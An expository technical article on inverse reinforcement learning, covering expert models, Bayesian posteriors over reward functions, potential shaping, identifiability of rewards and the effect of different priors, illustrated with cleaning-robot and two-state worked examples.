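# Identifiability and posterior spread over reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

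## Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a known reward and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The agent may be a taxi driver, a foraging animal, a physician or a program, and researchers call it the expert however well or badly it performs. Many different rewards usually fit the same record, so Bayesian methods return a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. Much of the difficulty is in interpreting the width of that distribution correctly.

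### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work models the expert's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

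A cleaning robot has two states, hall and dock, and its rewards are discounted by γ = 0.9 per step. In the hall it can wait or go, and going always takes it to the dock. In the dock it can only charge, which keeps it there. Each step in the dock gives a reward of 1, and each step in the hall gives 0. A robot that starts in the dock therefore has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The Q-value Q*(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

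Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best next action. For the robot, charging in the dock is worth 10, going is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because a robot that waits can still go one step later. The unknown Q* appears on both sides of the equation, but there is only one solution. One way to find it is to apply the right-hand side repeatedly to any starting guess, though this converges slowly when γ is close to 1, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

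### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. In the wording that Ramachandran and Amir give in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment, and has to determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), supplied algorithms for MDPs and encountered a problem they called degeneracy, which is that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to the simplest case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the observed one.

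Despite this trouble, copying the behaviour is not always enough, because sometimes the observer wants to know the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir mention poker programs that could exploit an opponent's fondness for certain hands. Economists have their own version of IRL, called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust describe its use on the Danish car market. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so researchers could not predict the effect of a lower tax from past behaviour alone. They estimated what car owners wanted and then computed how the owners would respond to other tax rates.

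The other reason is that environments change. If someone moves the robot's dock into a second room, a copied policy has no entry for that room, but a planner given the dock's reward of 1 can compute a new route. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give the common engineering case of demonstrations collected in a simulator for a machine that must work in the real world. They also note that rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can call for different behaviour in the new setting. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this ambiguity is harmless within the original environment under the usual assumptions about experts. Inferring a reward is therefore most useful in new environments, where its ambiguity can also cause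 harm.

### Reward weights and features

A reward could be a plain table with one number per state. Such a table grows with the environment, and it gives no guidance about states that the expert never visited. Most methods use a weighted sum instead:

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

The features φ are known, measurable properties of a state and action, and the reward weights w are unknown. The table is the special case with one feature per state, or per state-action pair. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this form with driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how a driver trades off different considerations. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the weights to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using features such as road type and number of lanes. According to Rawat and Rust, a much larger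 model of route preferences, built on Google Maps data, had 360 million parameters and was trained on 110 million trips.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return of any fixed policy is w·μ, where μ is the vector of expected discounted feature totals under that policy. Two policies with the same μ earn the same return whatever the weights are, so a preference between them cannot show up in the expert's returns.

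### Three models of the expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an expert model, a rule that links a reward to the probability of each action. Most of the literature uses one of three such rules.

The exactly optimal expert, which Ng and Russell assumed, takes only actions with the highest Q-value:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q*(s,a) = max_a′ Q*(s,a′)

This rule does not allow for mistakes. If the robot waits in the hall even once, every reward under which going is strictly better gets probability zero.

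The Boltzmann expert makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ*(s,a′))

The rationality coefficient β sets how sharply the expert favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the expert approaches exact optimality. The robot, whose two Q-values differ by 0.9, goes 71% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. Ramachandran and Amir write α for this coefficient, and Lazzati and Metelli divide by β where others multiply.

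The maximum-entropy expert, also called soft-optimal, treats randomness as something worth having. It maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + αH(π(·|s)), where H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of its choice: zero when the choice is certain, largest when all actions are equally likely. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the resulting policy from a single decision. Let the actions have values x_a, set α = 1, and look for the probabilities q that maximise Σ_a q_a x_a + H(q). Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives log q_a = x_a + constant. Hence q_a is proportional to exp(x_a), and the maximum itself equals log Σ_a exp(x_a). Putting that expression where the Bellman equation has its max, and restoring α, yields

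Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) α log Σ_a′ exp(Q_soft(s′,a′)/α)

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_soft(s,a′)/α)

The new term exceeds the ordinary max by at most α times the logarithm of the number of actions, so for small α the expert is close to optimal.

With 1/α in place of β, this policy has the same form as the Boltzmann policy. However, a Boltzmann expert evaluates each action as if all its later choices will be perfect, although it will still make errors, while a maximum-entropy expert allows for its later randomness and counts it as a benefit. In the robot example, waiting in the hall keeps a choice open and the dock offers none, so at α = 1 the maximum-entropy robot goes to the dock only 61% of the time. An observer who wrongly assumed a Boltzmann expert with β = 1 would conclude from that 61% that the dock's reward per step is 0.51 higher than the hall's, when the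 true difference is 1.

To show how a taste for randomness could be plausible, Skalse and Abate describe a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections, because someone who makes small mistakes needs a plan that survives them. Economists derive the same formulas without assuming this taste. In their model, the expert always picks the best action, but the value of each action includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts predict identical data, so no record of states and actions could favour one over the other.

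### Bayes' theorem for rewards

Let D be a record of states and actions, (s₁,a₁), …, (s_k,a_k). The observer begins with a prior p(R), which expresses how plausible each reward R was before any data came in. The expert model supplies the likelihood p(D|R). If the expert's policy stays the same over time, this is just the product of the probabilities π(a_i|s_i) that the model assigns under R. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

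p(R|D) = p(D|R) p(R) / p(D)

Suppose the robot has one of two reward functions, equally probable a priori, and β = 1. The first gives a reward of 1 at the dock and the second gives 0. The observer sees go, go, wait. This sequence has probability 0.711 × 0.711 × 0.289 = 0.146 under the first function and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 under the second, where both actions are equally likely. The posterior probability of the first function is therefore 54%. Twenty goes in thirty decisions, the same proportion, would raise it to 83%.

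The denominator was easy to compute here because p(D) is a sum over two candidates. With continuous weights, it becomes an integral of likelihood times prior over all possible w. Evaluating the integrand at a single w means solving the MDP for that reward, and each pass of the Bellman equation takes on the order of |A||S|² operations for |S| states and |A| actions. A grid with ten values per weight would require 10,000 such solutions for four weights and 10²⁰ for twenty. The integral is also hard to simplify algebraically because Q* is only piecewise linear in w, with a kink wherever the optimal policy changes. Sampling methods avoid computing the integral because, as Ramachandran and Amir explain, they need only the ratio of the posterior at two rewards, and p(D) cancels in that ratio.

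The sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula changes with the reward, so Ramachandran and Amir are mistaken to fold it into their constant. Doing so leaves a posterior proportional to the prior times exp(β Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i)). Adding 1 to both of the robot's rewards raises every Q-value by 10 and changes no action probability, so the likelihood should not change. At β = 1, the shortened formula instead multiplies it by e¹⁰, about 22,000, for every action in the record. A sampler that used this formula would drift toward large rewards simply because they are large.

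### One policy, three explanations

Ramachandran and Amir argue for a distribution over reward functions using an MDP with four states, s0 to s3, in which the expert always takes action a1. In s1, this action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, to s2 with probability 0.3 and to s3 with probability 0.3. Every other action is deterministic. At least three kinds of reward function are consistent with this policy. The reward may be high in s1, which would explain why the expert keeps trying to return there. It may instead be high in s2 or in s3, each of which the expert has a 0.3 probability of reaching from s1.

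A method that must return one reward has to break the tie. Ng and Russell preferred a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from its rivals. This heuristic is sensible, but it gives no information about which state the expert wants. The choice matters once the environment changes. If a1 in s1 were changed to always lead back to s1, an expert who wants s1 would be better off, while one who wants s2 would need another way to get there. A user with a single reward would not know that other rewards also explain the behaviour, whereas a posterior keeps all three explanations and gives the probability of each.

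### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A posterior can be wide because there are too few demonstrations, or because no number of demonstrations of that kind would determine the reward. The robot example shows both if the observer knows neither reward. Suppose the reward per step is d at the dock and h in the hall, and the expert is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. As long as d is at least h, the Q-value of going exceeds that of waiting by 0.9(d − h), so the observer can estimate d − h from how often the robot goes. If it goes in seven of ten decisions, the estimate is 0.94 with a standard error of roughly 0.8. If it goes in 711 of 1,000, the estimate is 1.00 with a standard error of 0.08. This part of the uncertainty shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations.

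The data cannot determine d and h separately. Rewards of 1 and 0, of 3 and 2, or of −4 and −5 give every possible record the same probability, so observing more decisions would not distinguish them. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely, and partially identifiable if such data would fix it only up to a set of equivalent rewards. Raising d and h by the same amount is an unidentified direction, a change to the weights that leaves the probability of all possible data unchanged. Plotted against d and h, the posterior is a ridge. More demonstrations make the ridge thinner, but only the prior limits its length. Lazzati and Metelli stress that some such ambiguity remains under all three expert models even when the observer knows the policy exactly, though the sets of equivalent rewards differ.

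How much an observer can learn about the reward depends on the expert's mistakes. An exactly optimal robot with d above h goes to the dock every time, so the observer learns from its first decision that d is at least h and learns nothing from later ones. A Boltzmann robot occasionally waits, and how often it does so carries information about how much better the dock is. The observer would learn more if this robot could also switch itself off for good, for a known payoff of zero. The rate at which it did so would show how d and h compare with zero, and enough data would determine both.

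## Which rewards the same behaviour cannot tell apart

Suppose an observer watches one expert in one environment forever, so that sampling error disappears. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the observer can then learn the policy by counting, because the share of visits to state s on which the expert takes action a converges to π(a|s). Similar counts give the transition probabilities. The remaining ambiguity about the reward depends on the model of how the expert chooses actions.

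### Potential shaping

Much of this ambiguity comes from moving reward between time steps. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where the expectation is over the next state s′. This change is called potential shaping. The expert gains v(s) now and gives up γE[v(s′)] now, but it gets v(s′) back one step later, when it is worth γv(s′) in today's terms. The later terms all cancel and only v(s) is left. Putting Q*(s,a) + v(s) into the Bellman equation for r′ confirms this:

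r(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] + γE[max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) + v(s′)] = Q*(s,a) + v(s)

Shaping adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state, so the differences between actions don't change. The same is true of soft Q-values, and in all three expert models the expert's behaviour depends only on these differences. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of every MDP, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Many papers write Φ for −v.

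For the cleaning robot, setting v(hall) = 0 and v(dock) = −10 leaves the reward for waiting at 0, lowers the reward for charging to 1 − 10 + 9 = 0, and raises the reward for going to 9. The robot now earns 9 for making the trip and nothing afterwards. Going is still worth 9 and waiting is still worth 8.1, so nobody could tell from any record of its behaviour whether the robot likes being at the dock or likes arriving there.

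Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where v = c/(1 − γ) in every state, since v − γv = c.

### Exactly optimal experts and the feasible set

An exactly optimal expert reveals only which actions it takes. A reward is compatible with those actions if some function v satisfies

r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] ≤ v(s) for every state and action, with equality for the actions the expert takes.

Here v(s) is the best return available from s. The inequality means that no action gives a higher return, and the equality means that the expert's actions attain v(s). The rewards that satisfy both conditions make up the feasible set. Ng and Russell derived a version of these conditions for rewards that depend only on the state, and Skalse and Abate use the same kind of inequality for rewards in general.

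Suppose the robot always goes to the dock, and let its rewards be x for waiting, y for going and z for charging. Then v(dock) = 10z and v(hall) = y + 9z, and the inequality for waiting reduces to x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z. The observer can learn only this inequality about the three rewards. It holds in half of three-dimensional space, so if the observer's prior gives r and −r equal probability, even unlimited data rules out only half of the prior probability.

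Any positive multiple of a feasible reward is feasible, and so is the sum of two feasible rewards, because the corresponding functions v scale and add in the same way. Every constant reward is feasible. So is a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other, since the expert then gets the largest possible reward at every step. Cao and colleagues allow the reward for the expert's action to be any positive number in each state, but some of these rewards are not feasible. For example, if a robot always waits in the hall and the reward is 0.1 for waiting, 1 for charging and 0 for going, then waiting forever is worth 1 and going is worth 9, so waiting is not optimal.

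How the expert breaks ties also matters. If it takes every optimal action at least sometimes, an action that never appears must be strictly worse, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Otherwise, an action that never appears may be just as good. Skalse and Abate prove that only an expert that takes every optimal action always reveals the full set of optimal policies.

### Soft-optimal experts

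A soft-optimal expert's action probabilities carry much more information than a list of optimal actions. Cao and colleagues, who write λ for the entropy weight α, worked out exactly what they leave open. Let

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s,a)/λ)

be the soft value of a state. Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal policy gives

λ log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V(s)

and since Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], the reward must be

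r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows everything on the right except V, and the data place no restriction on V at all. To see why, choose any function v and build a reward from this formula with v in place of V. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

λ log Σ_a exp((r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)])/λ) = λ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equation for this reward. The equation has only one solution, which makes v the soft value, and the policy that follows from it is exactly π. Cao and colleagues prove the uniqueness by looking at the states where v and the true soft value are furthest apart: discounting would shrink the gap at every step, so the gap has to be zero.

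The compatible reward functions are therefore λ log π(a|s) plus any shaping term, which has one free number per state. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward function has 50 values, but the policy has only 40 independent probabilities because the five in each state sum to one. That leaves 10 free numbers.

Cao and colleagues ran this case numerically, with a randomly generated reward, γ = 0.95 and λ = 1. They gave the fitting program the exact policy and the exact transition probabilities, so there was no statistical error, and started it from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy to within roughly one part in ten thousand but did not match the true reward.

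Setting v = 0 everywhere gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), the reward of an expert that ignores the future. This reward always fits, so a good fit is no evidence that an expert plans ahead. For example, the soft-optimal robot that goes to the dock 61% of the time behaves exactly like one that ignores the future and gets −0.49 for going, −0.95 for waiting and 0 for charging.

### Boltzmann experts and the scale of the reward

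For a Boltzmann expert, who chooses by Q*, the derivation changes slightly. Let v(s) be the largest Q-value in state s. The action with that Q-value is also the one the expert takes most often. Comparing any other action with it gives

Q*(s,a) − v(s) = (1/β) log(π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s))

The ordinary Bellman equation, Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)], then yields

r(s,a) = (1/β) log(π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s)) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

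Again, v can be any function of the state, because the logarithm is zero for the most frequent action and negative for the rest, so v(s) is the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann and soft-optimal policies leave the same changes to the reward undetermined. However, the rewards that fit a given policy usually differ between the two models, because their formulas differ by a term that depends on how predictable the expert is in each state, and shaping cannot usually absorb that term. The two sets of compatible rewards are therefore parallel and usually do not overlap.

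Both formulas contain a scale, 1/β or λ, that the observer may not know. Multiplying the reward by a positive number c multiplies every Q* by c, and dividing β by c cancels the effect. A robot that goes to the dock 99% of the time could have β = 5 and a dock reward of 1, or β = 1 and a dock reward of 5. Behaviour determines only the product βr, up to shaping, so the observer cannot tell a strong preference from low noise in the expert's choices. Setting β = 1 by convention means measuring the reward in units of the expert's noise.

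If the observer knows β, the expert's behaviour determines the scale of the reward, because doubling the reward would make mistakes rarer. An exactly optimal expert makes no mistakes, so its reward can always be rescaled without changing its behaviour. Skalse and Abate also show that a wrong value of β only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, though other errors in the expert model can be much more harmful.

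### A worked example with two states

Take two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and switch, which always succeed. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. A soft-optimal expert stays in state 1 with probability 0.8 and leaves state 2 with probability 0.8. The formula for soft-optimal experts gives

r(1,stay) = ln 0.8 + v₁ − 0.9v₁

r(1,switch) = ln 0.2 + v₁ − 0.9v₂

r(2,stay) = ln 0.2 + v₂ − 0.9v₂

r(2,switch) = ln 0.8 + v₂ − 0.9v₁

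Four rewards depend on two free numbers, v₁ and v₂.

Now suppose that the reward depends only on the state, so that both actions in state 1 give reward r₁ and both in state 2 give r₂. Equating the two expressions for state 1 gives 0.9(v₁ − v₂) = ln 4, as does equating those for state 2, so v₁ − v₂ = ln 4/0.9. Substituting back gives r₁ − r₂ = ln 4/0.9 ≈ 1.54, which leaves only a constant added to both rewards undetermined. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 would give the same difference here, because the most frequent action has the same probability in both states.

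The two equations agree only because the policy is symmetric. If the expert left state 2 with probability 0.7, the equation for state 1 would still give v₁ − v₂ = 1.54, but the equation for state 2 would give 0.94, so no state-only reward would fit. Data can therefore refute the assumption that rewards depend only on the state, although a good fit does not prove it. The unrestricted formula fits any policy that gives every action positive probability, so behaviour in one environment can never rule it out.

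The four rewards below produce exactly the same policy. The last column gives the probability that the expert stays in state 1 when it has only one decision left.

| Assumption | Stay in 1 | Leave 1 | Stay in 2 | Leave 2 | Stays in 1 on last decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future has no value (v₁ = v₂ = 0) | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 | 80% |
| Reward depends only on the state, with r₂ = 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
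| Staying pays 0 | 0 | −13.86 | 0 | 13.86 | over 99.99% |
| Switching pays 0 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 67% |

Economists reached the matching result earlier, in dynamic discrete choice models, where random shocks replace the taste for randomness. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not identify what people want in these models. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that even with the distribution of the shocks and the discount factor fixed, the payoff of one reference action must be known in every state before the data can identify the rest.

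The formula for soft-optimal experts shows why this is the right amount of extra information. If a reference action a₀ has reward 0 in every state, then v(s) = γE[v(s′)] − λ log π(a₀|s), where s′ is the state reached by taking a₀ in s. This gives one equation for each unknown v(s), and because γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution.

The last two rows of the table use this normalisation, one with staying as the reference action and the other with switching. Both are ordinary ways to set a zero point, but the largest payoff in one row is 19 times the largest in the other. The two rows give the same predictions in the original setting. When only one decision is left, one predicts that the expert almost never leaves state 1, while the other predicts that the expert leaves a third of the time.

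### States that the expert never reaches

The results so far assume a finite number of states, all of which the expert visits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the soft-optimal case to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as the positions and speeds of a robot arm. Its tasks have a fixed length and no discounting, so the shaping function can vary by time step and is zero after the last one. The paper proves that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by a shaping term plus an arbitrary change on state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero.

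A soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability, so the state-action pairs it can never reach depend only on the starting state and the transition probabilities, not on the reward. For example, if a cleaning robot starts in the dock and cannot reach the hall, watching it charge reveals nothing about the hall's rewards for waiting and going.

An exactly optimal expert may also deliberately avoid a room, either because it is unpleasant or merely because it is not worth the walk. The inequalities set an upper bound on how attractive the room can be, but no lower bound.

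### Restricting the reward to features

In the worked example, requiring the reward to depend only on the state removed one of the two free numbers because it ruled out most shaping terms. Cao and colleagues show that, if some state-only reward fits the policy, the data determine it up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action in each state. This means the expert's actions must sufficiently influence which state comes next. The condition fails if there is only one action, or if the environment alternates between day and night whatever the expert does. In the second case, adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward changes no decision.

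For rewards of the form w·φ(s,a), the same idea gives a general rule. Changing the weights by a vector u changes the reward by u·φ(s,a). If that change is a shaping term, u is an unidentified direction. If it is not, and the expert reaches every state, enough data will reveal it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for soft-optimal experts, with an allowance for unreached pairs, and their proof also supplies a way to find the unidentified directions. For each feature, compute its advantage: how much the action just taken raises the expected future total of that feature, compared with the average over the expert's actions in that state. Collect these numbers into a vector A_t at each time step t, and form the matrix

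H = (1/λ) Σ_t E[A_t A_tᵀ]

A direction u is unidentified exactly when Hu = 0, which means that in each reachable state, the expected future total of u·φ is the same for every action the expert can take. H depends on the weights, but the set of directions satisfying Hu = 0 does not. An observer can therefore find the unidentified directions before collecting any demonstrations by choosing any weights, computing the policy and H, and solving Hu = 0.

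Restricting the reward to linear combinations of a small set of features often rules out shaping. With 10 states and 5 actions, the shaping terms form a 10-dimensional subspace of the 50-dimensional space of reward tables. If there are 40 or fewer features with randomly chosen values, almost surely no nonzero linear combination of them is a shaping term.

But people do not choose features at random, and some of the features they choose are shaping terms, which do not change which policy is optimal. Two examples are a feature that always equals 1, in a task that never ends, and discounted progress towards a goal, D(s) − γE[D(s′)], where D is the remaining distance. No amount of data can determine the weight on either. Ordinary progress, D(s) − E[D(s′)], is nearly the same as discounted progress when γ is close to 1, so its weight may be identifiable in principle but still take an enormous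 number of demonstrations to estimate.

### When an ending fixes the constant

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the value of an action by c times the expected discounted number of steps that remain. This number is the same for every action both in a task that never ends, where it is 1/(1 − γ), and in a task of fixed length, so behaviour does not reveal c in either. Cao and colleagues show that in a task of fixed length, c cannot be determined even if the observer knows the reward for the final state.

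The constant c affects behaviour when the expert's actions influence how soon the task ends and the value of ending is fixed. A positive c then favours prolonging the task, and a negative c favours ending it sooner. Skalse and colleagues account for this in their definition of shaping by requiring v = 0 at terminal states, where the reward is zero forever.

Suppose the expert in the worked example has a third action in state 1, quit, which ends the task. In that state it stays with probability 0.76, switches with probability 0.19 and quits with probability 0.05, and it behaves as before in state 2. With a state-only reward, comparing staying with quitting gives 0.9v₁ = ln(0.76/0.05), so v₁ ≈ 3.02. Comparing staying with switching again gives v₁ − v₂ ≈ 1.54. The rewards are then uniquely determined, with r₁ ≈ 0.03 and r₂ ≈ −1.46.

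This level depends on the expert model. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 and the same probabilities would have r₁ ≈ 0.30 and r₂ ≈ −1.24. It does not count future randomness as a benefit, so its reward must be higher to explain why it so seldom quits.

The ending does less to identify a reward that also depends on the action. Both v₁ and v₂ remain free, and the payoff for quitting changes with v₁. Adding the same constant to every action's reward no longer leaves behaviour unchanged, but two other changes still do.

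### When the differences matter

A user may not need to identify the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues formalise this by treating a data source as a function f that maps a reward to observable data, such as a policy. Two rewards belong to the same class if f gives the same data for both, and unlimited data can identify the class but not the reward within it. They treat the intended use as a second function, g, that maps a reward to what the user wants, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if any two rewards with the same output under f also have the same output under g. The method also covers other data, such as people's comparisons between trajectories.

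If Q-values leave the reward too ambiguous for some purpose, so does anything computed from them, including a Boltzmann policy, because further computation cannot restore lost information.

Skalse and Abate apply the framework to the three expert models and find that data from a Boltzmann or soft-optimal expert determine how all policies rank by expected return in the original environment. Shaping cannot change this ranking because its terms again cancel, adding only the expected value of v at the starting state to every policy's return. An exactly optimal expert reveals only which policies are at the top of the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that, in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently.

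Using the reward in a new environment is much riskier. Skalse and Abate allow rewards to depend on the next state as well, which reveals an ambiguity that is not visible when rewards are written as r(s,a). Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the expert behaves as before. But if the probability of the first outcome rises to 51%, the same change raises the action's expected reward by 20. Shaping has a similar weakness, because the term γE[v(s′)] uses the old transition probabilities and discount factor.

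Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, positive rescaling and changes that leave the expected reward over next states the same. It ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, every class of rewards that the old data cannot separate contains pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next.

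These theorems concern the worst pairs of rewards in each class. A small change in the environment produces a large disagreement only if the rewards contain very large terms that cancelled in the original environment. A prior that gives such rewards little probability makes the worst case unlikely, but the demonstrations do not, because extreme rewards fit them just as well as moderate ones.

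## Building a posterior: prior, expert model and scale

If extreme rewards fit the demonstrations as well as moderate ones do, only the prior can make them improbable. To see what the prior contributes, split the unknown weights into a part x that affects behaviour and a part y that does not. The likelihood depends only on x, so Bayes' theorem gives

p(x, y|D) = p(x|D) p(y|x)

Demonstrations change the distribution of x, but the distribution of y given x stays the same as in the prior, however many demonstrations arrive. For the cleaning robot, whose reward per step is d at the dock and h in the hall, x is the difference d − h and y is the average (d + h)/2.

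### Priors that treat states separately

Ramachandran and Amir propose a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing about the reward in advance. Each state's reward is equally likely to take any value between −Rmax and Rmax, so the possible rewards fill a cube. Let Rmax be 1, and suppose unlimited data show that d − h = 1. Then d can lie between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If the difference were 1.8, d could lie only between 0.8 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The robot's behaviour provides no information about the level in either case, but a larger difference leaves less room for it inside the cube. The uniform prior also favours small differences, giving 75% probability to a difference smaller than 1 although differences of up to 2 are possible.

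Ramachandran and Amir suggest an unbounded uniform prior over rewards for an observer who does not want to choose Rmax. This fails when some direction in reward space is unidentified. Rewards along that direction explain the behavior equally well, so the posterior density stays constant over an infinite length and cannot be normalized into a probability distribution.

A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ on each reward keeps the spread along the ridge finite. The level has a standard deviation of 0.71σ, which the demonstrations don't change. Density along the ridge is highest where the sum of the squared rewards is smallest. For d − h = 1, that point is d = 0.5 and h = −0.5.

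A Laplace prior has density proportional to exp(−|r|/b), where b sets its width, so it penalises absolute values instead of squares. Ramachandran and Amir recommend either a Gaussian or a Laplace prior for problems in which most states have negligible rewards, but the two priors set the overall level of the rewards differently. Suppose a home has three rooms and a dock, and the data show that the rooms are equally rewarding and the dock is worth 1 more. The most probable rewards under the Gaussian are −0.25 for each room and 0.75 for the dock, because their mean must be zero. Under the Laplace prior they are 0 for each room and 1 for the dock, because their median must be zero. When most states are equally rewarding, their most probable rewards are therefore zero under the Laplace prior, but not generally under the Gaussian. Ramachandran and Amir also state without proof that Ng and Russell's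 algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the observer knows the expert's whole policy.

For planning problems with a few goals, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta prior with density proportional to 1/√(r(1 − r)), for rewards between 0 and 1. The density peaks at both ends, and its symmetry makes high rewards as likely as low ones. A problem with few goals therefore needs a lopsided version, such as a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9, whose mean is 0.1. The symmetric prior also creates two peaks along the ridge. If d − h = 0.5, the density is highest at d = 0.5, h = 0 and at d = 1, h = 0.5. A user might think the demonstrations support two rival explanations, when both peaks come from the prior.

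### Priors that link states

Neighbouring states often have similar rewards. In an adventure game, for instance, it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. Ramachandran and Amir model this with an Ising prior, which they borrow from the physics of magnets:

p(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards. For two neighbours whose rewards have difference x and mean y, the product R(s)R(s′) equals y² − x²/4. A negative J therefore makes large differences less probable, as intended, but it also makes means far from zero more probable than means near zero. The rewards need bounds to keep the mean finite, and H determines whether the upper or the lower bound is more likely.

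Ramachandran and Amir tested this prior on generated adventure games with up to 1,000 states, and its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from uniform and Gaussian priors. However, this closeness depends partly on directions in reward space that the demonstrations give no information about. A prior that suits the game will give better estimates in those directions even if it predicts behaviour no better.

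Gaussian processes link states through their features. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the rewards of any finite set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, set the covariance between two states with features x and x′ to

k(x,x′) = σ² exp(−½ Σ_j λ_j (x_j − x′_j)²)

plus a small correction for numerical stability. A large λ_j means that states which differ in feature j can have very different rewards, and λ_j = 0 means that the feature is irrelevant. The method learns these numbers from the demonstrations. In one test on a 32 × 32 grid, the reward was positive near objects of two particular colours at once and negative near objects of only the first. A weighted sum of the distances to these objects cannot express such a rule. With 16 or more demonstrations, the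 method consistently found rewards that led to policies as good as those computed from the true reward, while methods restricted to weighted sums did worse.

Correlation between the rewards of different states changes what the observer is uncertain about under the prior. If the rewards of two states are independent, each with standard deviation 1, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 and their average has one of 0.71. With a correlation of 0.9, these become 0.45 and 0.97. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer is then fairly sure that the two rewards are similar, but less sure of their average.

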